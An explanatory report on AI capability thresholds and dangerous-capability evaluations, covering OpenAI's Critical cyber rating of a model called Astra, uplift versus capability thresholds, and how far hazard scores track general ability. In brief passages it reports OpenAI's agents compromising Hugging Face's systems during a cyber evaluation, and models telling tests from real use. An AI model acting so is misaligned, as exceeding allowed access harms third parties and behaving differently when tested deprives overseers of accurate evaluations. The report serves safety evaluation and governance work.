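# Capability thresholds in dangerous-capability evaluations: separating hazard from general competence

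## What is a capability threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which an AI developer or a law requires stricter treatment of a model. To check whether a model has reached it, developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these evaluations concern cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards, such as filters on users' requests, access restricted to vetted customers, and stronger protection of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters.

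The practice was voluntary at first. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to state the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless reduced (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Twelve companies published or updated a policy with such thresholds in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). A few jurisdictions have since begun to turn parts of the practice into law, and OpenAI (2026) has published a document that matches its policy to the requirements of California and the European Union. Some laws also use a compute threshold, a cut-off on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

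### From a harm scenario to safeguards

In late summer 2026, OpenAI placed a model called Astra above the highest cyber level in its policy and published enough about the decision for outsiders to follow each step.

Setting a capability threshold starts with a harm scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to describe the attacker, the vulnerabilities and techniques the attack depends on, its stages, and how much damage it would do. It also advises them to mark the stages where attackers tend to get stuck and a model would help most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools (those of 2021, for instance), and either immediate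 or beyond repair.

"Severe" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California and New York laws on frontier models, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, set a lower threshold, at more than 50 people or one billion dollars. The scenario for the top cyber level is an attacker acting alone who breaks into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own systems.

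The company derives a written threshold from the scenario. OpenAI has two levels in each field. At the High level, a model significantly increases existing risks, and safeguards must be in place before release. At the Critical level, it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and safeguards must be in place during development. A model equipped with tools is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is code that takes control of a system through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

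On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It immediately tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet them. Treating a model as above a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it is, as OpenAI did here, is called precautionary classification. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did the same for biological weapons in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

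By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on which models write exploits for flaws that are already public. A model's score on a test like this, meant to measure a dangerous capability, is a hazard score. OpenAI did not fully trust this one because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, which is known as contamination. Contamination is a typical confounder, something other than the dangerous capability that changes the score. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and needed much less output to do it. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

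Neither benchmark measures the ability the threshold describes, because both start from known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The closest evidence came from tests in which experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found new flaws and combined them so that opening a single web file let it escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. These results come from only two targets, whereas the written threshold refers to many critical systems and to exploits of every severity. OpenAI used judgement to decide whether these results met the threshold. It named no cut-off, meaning a measured value at which the threshold would be treated as crossed, and none visibly affected the decision.

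The last step is to apply safeguards, but OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets no standard of protection for its Critical level. It only requires the company to halt further development until it has specified one. OpenAI worked out the protections in the weeks around the model's arrival: isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It held back one large training run until 28 August, partly because of the threshold. Another cause of the delay was a two-week pause in some training after OpenAI's agents, during a cyber evaluation, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

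Two days after declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI announced the model's release as GPT‑6 Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced security work. OpenAI warned everyone else that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind uses a similar process with an extra stage. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which should give the company time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal and external experts assess it more closely, and the company then makes a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards,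 but if the model still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold instead. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind sets the critical level in advance and reserves the right to choose the specific safeguards when a model reaches it.

### What a model can do and how much it helps

OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's only cyber level describes how much a model helps people carry out attacks. OpenAI's High level applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's level, "Cyber uplift level 1", applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional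 expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

A model that can break into a company network unaided gives little uplift if criminals can already buy a kit that does the job as well. Conversely, a model that cannot complete any attack on its own could give a great deal of uplift if it reliably explains the one step at which beginners fail, even though it would do poorly on a test of autonomous hacking. A developer can check for capability by testing the model alone, but measuring uplift requires a comparison, ideally between people who have the model and people who do not. Under Google DeepMind's wording, uplift must also translate into expected harm, which depends on how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage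 each success does.

Anterola and colleagues class both of OpenAI's cyber levels as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as uplift-based, and they conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. This seems right as a reading of the threshold texts. The contrast is less sharp in the context of OpenAI's whole framework, because the company considers whether a harm was already possible with older tools when it decides which fields to track. OpenAI makes that comparison once for the whole field of cybersecurity and doesn't have to repeat it for each model.

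OpenAI uses an uplift threshold for biology. A model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the production of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's corresponding level concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level in this field for harm that would be significant but not severe. It has no lower level for cyber. Anthropic divides the field by the novelty of the weapon, much as OpenAI does. Its CB‑1 level concerns known chemical and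 biological weapons, and CB‑2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, having dropped the category from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026.

If developers measured uplift against whatever tools exist today, each new public model would raise the baseline, and the next one would appear to add little even while the total help available to an attacker kept growing. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this. However, when Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may count in the release's favour that other public models are equally capable and less well protected.

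None of this wording is final. Google DeepMind's text is version 3.1, from April 2026, and OpenAI's dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its text because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels. OpenAI still used the Critical label that autumn.

### Why a test can only stand in for the threshold

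Developers cannot test a model by letting it attack a real power grid or help a volunteer make a pathogen, so evaluators use substitutes. The easiest to run is a quiz on a subject such as laboratory methods, which shows whether the model knows the steps but not whether a beginner could carry them out with its help. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The most elaborate substitute in cybersecurity is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack.

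Anterola and colleagues use a range of this last type, a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from start to finish. They call it the best public stand-in for the capability that the cyber thresholds describe, but add that it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. One reason is that every model starts with the same access to the network, so that results are comparable. The range therefore does not test how an attacker would get in, whether by tricking an employee or through a flaw in an exposed server.

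A substitute can also understate the danger. Models do better with good instructions, suitable tools and more computing time, and evaluators' effort to get the best performance from a model is called elicitation. If they put in too little, the model looks safer than it will be in the hands of a determined user. Google DeepMind tries to equip models in its tests as others are likely to equip them later, so it has to guess what those others will build. A score can therefore overstate or understate the real danger, and the score alone does not show which. The rest of the procedure depends on OpenAI's own condition that tests should closely track the potential for harm.

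### One skill with two uses

A program might reserve space for 256 characters when it reads a file name but never check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. A software engineer has to notice this flaw to fix it, and an attacker has to notice it to write a name whose extra characters take control of the program. Security teams often write such exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious. A model that gets better at reading and writing code therefore also does better on tests of hacking, even if nobody has trained it to attack anything.

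OpenAI's own services are built on this overlap. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, which describes OpenAI's access programme for security professionals, lists finding vulnerabilities alongside code review and checking repairs as defenders' work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity and began to fix. The same model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI rated the model Critical and limited it to vetted customers.

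The scores have risen with general progress. OpenAI reported 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise for GPT‑5 in August 2025 and 76% three months later for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a model tuned for programming, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company linked the gains in particular to models' growing ability to work for longer on their own, which is useful for almost any task. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models of a new family, including the cheapest, as High both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. These two fields share so little subject matter that the same models are unlikely to have reached the same level in both by coincidence. A likely explanation is general capability, the shared ability that makes a model do well on many unrelated tests and that researchers usually estimate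 from a set of benchmarks.

These cases are suggestive at most, because a programming model may also have had more practice on security problems, and a High classification can reflect caution as much as measured skill. There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI gave one version of GPT‑5.6 extra training in finding zero-days and building exploit chains, which would be pointless if general ability were all that mattered. But the same training made the model refuse fewer risky requests, which can raise its score on a hacking test without any gain in skill.

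It is still unclear how far hazard can be separated from general capability, whether in scoring models, training them or designing tests. If a hazard score mostly reflects general capability, a threshold may do little more than pick out the newest and strongest models.

It is also unclear which other factors, such as contamination, elicitation and refusals, affect the score. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

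As models improve, more of them will cross any fixed threshold, and the safeguards that apply above it will affect the engineer fixing the file-name bug as well as the attacker who wants to exploit it.

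## How much of a hazard score is general ability?

If skill at reading code raises a model's score on hacking tests, models that do well on ordinary benchmarks should also do well on tests of dangerous capability. Researchers can check this by giving many models both kinds of test and comparing the rankings. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) did this with 26 chat models and many tests that people in the field describe as measuring safety. The title term means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety, for example by training a larger model and advertising its better score on a "safety" test on which larger models always do better.

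Their models are now far behind the frontier, so the figures are out of date. The method is still a good way to find out how much a hazard score reflects general capability.

### From a table of benchmarks to one general score

The method starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per ordinary benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and MedQA (medical exams). A score of 60% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so they rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each entry then shows how many standard deviations a model is above or below the benchmark's average.

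The next step is principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising a table in fewer numbers. It finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. This set of weights is the first principal component. If w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights and z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores, then:

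general score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The best such sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would account for only about a twelfth of the variation in a large table. The general scores ranged from −7.56 for the tiny Qwen‑1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, with Llama‑3 8B at 1.10.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by general score and by result on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They made the same comparison with the amount of computation used in training, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it.

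The paper measured hazard with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Scores correlated with general capability at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper reports these as −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0% because it scores every test so that higher means safer, and on WMDP a model that knows less counts as safer. The WMDP rows below reverse the sign, so a positive number means that more capable models tend to know more.

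| Test | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.668 |

WMDP followed general capability more closely than GPQA did, even though GPQA is an ordinary science exam. The last two rows concern how a model behaves. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They were also more sycophantic, meaning that they were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to the user. *PropensityBench* (2025), a later benchmark of what models tend to do rather than what they can do, found a correlation of only about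 0.10 between safe behaviour and ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. The close link with general capability therefore applies to tests of knowledge and skill, which capability thresholds rely on.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues give the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks, which is 0.675. All three WMDP figures are well above that, but this doesn't show that WMDP measures general capability better than the capability benchmarks do. The 0.675 is based on correlations between single benchmarks, each with its own quirks, whereas the WMDP figures are correlations with a combined score in which many of the quirks cancel out.

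A fairer yardstick for WMDP is how strongly a typical benchmark correlates with the general score. The first component's 70.8% share of the variation equals the average squared correlation between each benchmark and the general score, so a typical benchmark in the table has a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84. This figure is slightly high because each of those benchmarks is itself part of the general score, and it refers to ordinary correlations, whereas Ren and colleagues used rank correlations for WMDP. Even so, WMDP's 0.81 to 0.875 is very close to it, so in this sample a test of weapons knowledge correlated with general ability about as strongly as a typical academic benchmark did.

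Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse safety scores and developers therefore can't advertise capability gains as safety progress. The same correlation is a problem for capability thresholds, because a WMDP cut-off would have sorted these 26 models in much the same way as a cut-off on exam results.

### What a correlation of 0.875 leaves over

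It is possible to work out roughly how similar the two sortings would be. Suppose that hazard scores and general scores both follow a bell curve, that their correlation is 0.875, and that a developer applies stricter treatment to the top fifth of models on hazard. Out of 100 models, 20 are in that group. About 72% of them, or 14 models, are also in the top fifth on general ability. If the two scores were unrelated, only four would be. (Treating 0.875 as a rank correlation, as it is in the paper, raises the 72% to about 73%.)

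That leaves 28%, or about six models, that score in the top fifth on hazard but not on general ability. By the same calculation, about five of the six are in the next fifth down on general ability, and one is lower still.

Some of these models would really have more hazardous skill than their general ability suggests, perhaps because the developer trained them further in security or virology. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, notes that highly specialised models can score low on its index of general capability despite being very capable in their own field. Other models would be among the six because of measurement error, such as lucky guesses, contamination, or a general test that suited them badly. The correlation does not show how many of the six are specialists and how many are flukes. The specialists are the main reason for having a separate hazard test, since a general test would miss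 them.

An equal number of models, about six, would be in the top fifth on general ability but not on hazard. Some may have less knowledge of weapons, and others may have refused to answer the hazard questions.

The overlap between the top fifth on hazard and the top fifth on general ability shrinks quickly as the correlation between the two scores falls. At a correlation of 0.73, the overlap is only about 59%.

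### Why frontier models may be harder to rank

The 26 models in the 2024 sample varied enormously in ability. A model with half a billion parameters does badly at chemistry, arithmetic and hacking, and a much larger one does better at all three. A sample that includes both will therefore show a strong correlation between almost any two tests of skill. But decisions about capability thresholds mostly concern the few strongest models, which are much closer together in ability.

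In the example above, keeping only the top fifth of models on general ability lowers the correlation between hazard and general scores from 0.875 to about 0.65, and keeping only the top twentieth lowers it to about 0.56. The correlation falls because restricting the range removes most of the differences in general ability but leaves the differences specific to the hazard test as large as before. Hazard scores can therefore track general ability closely across all models and still rank two leading models in an order that their general scores would not predict.

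A wide range of release dates has a similar effect. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the median rank correlation is 0.73 across all pairs of the 15 benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models were tested on each benchmark. The results for METR's time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT‑2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any test would rank those two models in the same order. The results for Fiction.liveBench include only models from December 2024 onwards, a span narrow enough that some of the models could rank differently on other benchmarks.

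Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date from benchmark scores. Across 19 models with complete results on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval (a programming test), the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line, which shows whether it is better or worse than others of its age. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation in these distances, and their average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

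General capability therefore reflects more than newer models being better at everything, but the raw correlations do exaggerate its role. If release date explained as much of a hazard score and of general ability as it did of Krakauer's benchmarks, a correlation of 0.875 between them would fall to between 0.55 and 0.76. This correction may not quite fit the 2024 sample, where differences in size probably mattered more than differences in age. In that sample, WMDP biology correlated even more strongly with training compute than with general capability.

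Krakauer also argues that models have become less alike. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers choosing different designs and specialities. However, each figure comes from only seven models, so a single unusual model can change it considerably. For the period after September 2024, he had complete results for only four models on four benchmarks, which is too few for a meaningful test.

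### One deep ability or many trained separately

A strong common component can have more than one explanation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general capability, starts from this component and combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model one ability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise as ability increases. Many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, and this overlap is enough to place all the benchmarks on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT‑5 at 150.

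In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also applied principal component analysis to data from the 39 benchmarks behind an earlier version of the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. That share is lower than the 70.8% in the 2024 sample or Krakauer's 90%. A likely reason is that Epoch AI's data cover a wider mix of tasks, such as interpreting video, playing games and operating a computer. Many models also had missing scores, which Epoch AI estimated from similar models, and this could also have affected the result.

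A second component was weaker, on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks with tools and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI interprets this as a reflection of Anthropic's priorities, since the company has concentrated on programming agents and this has not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

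Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once and the scores still rise together.

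Claudiness counts slightly in favour of the contingent world. Epoch AI thinks the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would hardly need this material if one ability were enough. But it adds that this training might also improve performance on other tasks. Researchers could test models on something unusual that nobody had trained them for, and see whether the results still followed general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the models were trained on.

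The difference between the two worlds matters for capability thresholds. In the deep world, improving a model's physics and programming also improves its hacking, whether or not anyone wants that, so a hazard score would be an indirect measure of general ability. In the contingent world, hazardous skills grow because developers train them or something very close to them, so a hazard test could reveal a difference between two models with the same ECI.

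Researchers also disagree about how many components there are. Krakauer compared his components with those in randomly shuffled versions of his table, and only the first was larger than chance would explain. He still argues that, apart from this common component, abilities trade off against one another. When he subtracted it from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24.

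That average is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction produces it almost automatically. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so the leftovers from each model's five scores add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. When five sets of leftovers of similar size add up to zero, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The individual pairings are more informative. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work differ to some extent.

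The ADeLe Team, which developed another way of describing what models can do, objects to counting components at all. Different studies of language models have found one, two and three components, and the team attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and tests. An ability shows up as a component only if the models in the sample differ in it, so the analysis cannot detect an ability that every model has or that none has.

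This could easily happen with a dangerous skill. If no model in a sample can write a working exploit for a modern browser, the analysis will find no exploit-writing component, even if that skill is separate from general ability. The component could appear two years later, when some models can write such exploits and others cannot. A sample from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to whether the cyber skills of 2026 form a separate ability.

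The ADeLe Team instead begins with a fixed list of 18 abilities, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. It rates how much of each ability a question demands and works out each model's profile from its successes and failures at different levels of demand. The profiles predicted fairly well which questions 15 models would get right, including questions from tasks outside the data used to make the predictions. The team objects that the ECI's single number explains little and that its scale shifts whenever Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks. But the team chose the 18 abilities in advance, so its profiles do not show that the abilities develop independently.

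### Current tests of biology and cyber skills

Nobody seems to have published an update of the 2024 calculation using the biology and cyber tests that developers use in 2026 and a current index of general capability. WMDP is still in use. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes it among the biology and chemistry tests for a programming model, and reports that the model did no better on the whole set than other openly available models of similar capability, such as Qwen3‑Coder and gpt‑oss‑120b. This comparison shows that the model has no unusual hazardous knowledge for its level of capability, but it does not show whether that level is itself too high.

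*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison in biology, tested 32 models on 631 requests to design a protein with the function of a known toxin. A response counted as harmful only if the model complied, prediction software rated the sequence as a plausible protein, and a classifier labelled it toxic. Scores ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the scores are a warning signal and do not establish that any of the proteins would work.

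This score had almost no correlation with how often a model refused (−0.05), but it had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of requests for which the model produced a sequence of acceptable length. Quan and colleagues conclude that skill at generating biological sequences determines the score far more than safety training does. However, part of the 0.82 correlation is built in, because a response can count as harmful only if it contains a sequence of acceptable length. The correlation also covers only one biological skill, and the researchers did not compare the results with an index of general capability.

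Their results for individual models suggest that such a comparison would be less tidy than the one for WMDP. Three DeepSeek models refused almost no requests, so refusals cannot explain the differences between them. The oldest, DeepSeek‑V3, scored 24.4%, and the much newer V3.2 scored 18.4%. The newer model wrote sequences of acceptable length more often, but fewer of its responses passed all the checks. Gemini‑3‑Flash, the smaller and cheaper model in its family, scored 50.7%, against 28.5% for Gemini‑3‑Pro. Refusals explain some of that gap, since the scores are about 54% and 39% if we count only the requests that each model answered.

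Designing a toxin-like protein is close to the unusual kind of test Epoch AI had in mind, because few developers of chat models are likely to have trained for it. Scores that do not rise with each new model are some evidence for the contingent world, but the evidence is limited because prediction software judged the sequences and each model had only one attempt at each request.

Epoch AI has begun to measure cyber skills in the right way. Its *Domain-specific ECI* takes the difficulty of each benchmark from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability from the benchmarks in one field alone. The results show how far ability in one field can differ from general ability. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software engineering than their general ECI would suggest. They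 have scored lower in mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level, a small difference on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT‑5.

The cybersecurity version also uses tests that are not part of the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which concern writing exploits for known flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

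This could mean that Mythos Preview has more cyber skill than its general ability explains, which would make it one of the 28% in the earlier example. But Epoch AI measured the lead against the trend in cyber scores, so the result would look the same if the model were just as far ahead in general ability. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to compare its cyber score with its general ECI, as Epoch AI has done for software engineering and mathematics. The comparison would also have to allow for tests on which scores are near the maximum. Epoch AI found that scores had reached that level on several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT‑5.5, which made any real difference between the models hard to see.

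### Why skills that rise together may still be separable

Even if someone repeated the calculation with current frontier models and again found a correlation near 0.875, that would not show that any one model needs its hazardous knowledge to be good at other things, because the correlation describes a population of models. Similarly, pupils who are good at French also tend to be good at chemistry, but a pupil who never studies chemistry won't learn it in French lessons.

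Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, which may be enough to make scores rise together without any shared mechanism inside the models. A developer who uses more computation usually also trains on more text. That text includes more algebra, code and virology, so the model's scores improve on all three. This would explain why WMDP scores correlate highly with both general capability and training compute, even if knowledge of viruses did nothing to improve a model's algebra.

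The correlations therefore reflect how developers have trained models so far, and a developer who chose different training material might get a different result. To find out, researchers have to change the training of a single model, for instance by removing the hazardous material, and test which other abilities it loses.

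## Can general ability grow while the dangerous skill is left out?

A developer who wants a capable model without a particular dangerous skill can keep the relevant material out of its training, or train it as usual and then try to remove the skill. Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skill in commercial models close to the frontier. For biological weapons, researchers have trained or altered small models and compared them with otherwise similar ones. These experiments are better controlled than the hacking cases but involve far weaker models.

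### Claude models without cyber training

Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that its hacking ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees attack skills across the field as increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

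If hacking skill grows by itself as models improve, a developer has to hold it back deliberately. Anthropic first tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber skill. On AISI's expert-level security tasks, Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The gap doesn't show how much the experiment achieved, because Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the reduction.

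Anthropic took a simpler approach with the next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for the comparison tests, so refusals should not have lowered the scores much.

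Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers about 830 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, in 228 open-source projects. The model gets the latest patched version of the software and no hints about where to find flaws. It earns 0.2 points for crashing the program through a memory error, more for gaining partial control of the memory, and the full point for taking over what the program does next. In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that an older Claude model found in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Each model had 250 attempts, against a version of the browser's JavaScript engine without the usual outer sandbox. CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages.

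| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 in every row, although Anthropic had trained neither model on cyber tasks. The models were released about two months apart, and general progress was apparently enough to raise the share of successful Firefox exploits from 9% to 52%.

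It may have slowed the growth of some skills more than others. Opus 5 closed nearly all of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz. On complete exploits, it closed about three quarters of the gap in ExploitBench, a little over half in the Firefox test and less than a third in OSS-Fuzz. The OSS-Fuzz figure is uncertain because the counts are so small, at 4 exploits for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5. If the two models were equally good at writing these exploits, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The Firefox difference, 131 exploits against 221 in the same number of attempts, is much too large to be luck.

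Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equal in general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, cites Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts Opus 5 at 162.1 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available counterpart of Mythos 5, at 161. A cut-off on that index would not separate the two models, while a cut-off on Firefox exploits could put Mythos 5 above the line and Opus 5 below it. Such a case would justify a separate hazard test.

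### Competing explanations for the exploit gap

The comparison would be much more informative if Anthropic had also trained a version of Opus 5 that differed only in having added cyber training. Without one, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could be due to any difference between them.

Mowshowitz suspects that size matters as well as training. He thinks a larger model gains most on the most complex and dangerous tasks, and less on everyday ones. Two models could then score the same on a general index made up largely of everyday tasks, even if the larger one was far better at building a long chain of exploits. In that case, Anthropic would have got much the same gap by making a smaller model and training it on everything.

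Mythos Preview is a further reason to doubt that the missing training explains the whole gap, because according to Anthropic it became good at writing exploits without specific training. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* gives its results on two of the same tests. It scored on 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5, but wrote a working exploit for Firefox 70.8% of the time, against 52.4% for Opus 5. The test set-ups may have differed a little.

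The two statements about training may not mean the same thing, however. A company that doesn't set out to teach hacking might still leave security exercises in a large collection of programming problems because they are good programming problems, while a company that intentionally avoids cyber tasks would presumably remove them. If that is the difference, Mythos Preview was trained on some security exercises that Opus 5 was not, even though neither model was meant to learn hacking.

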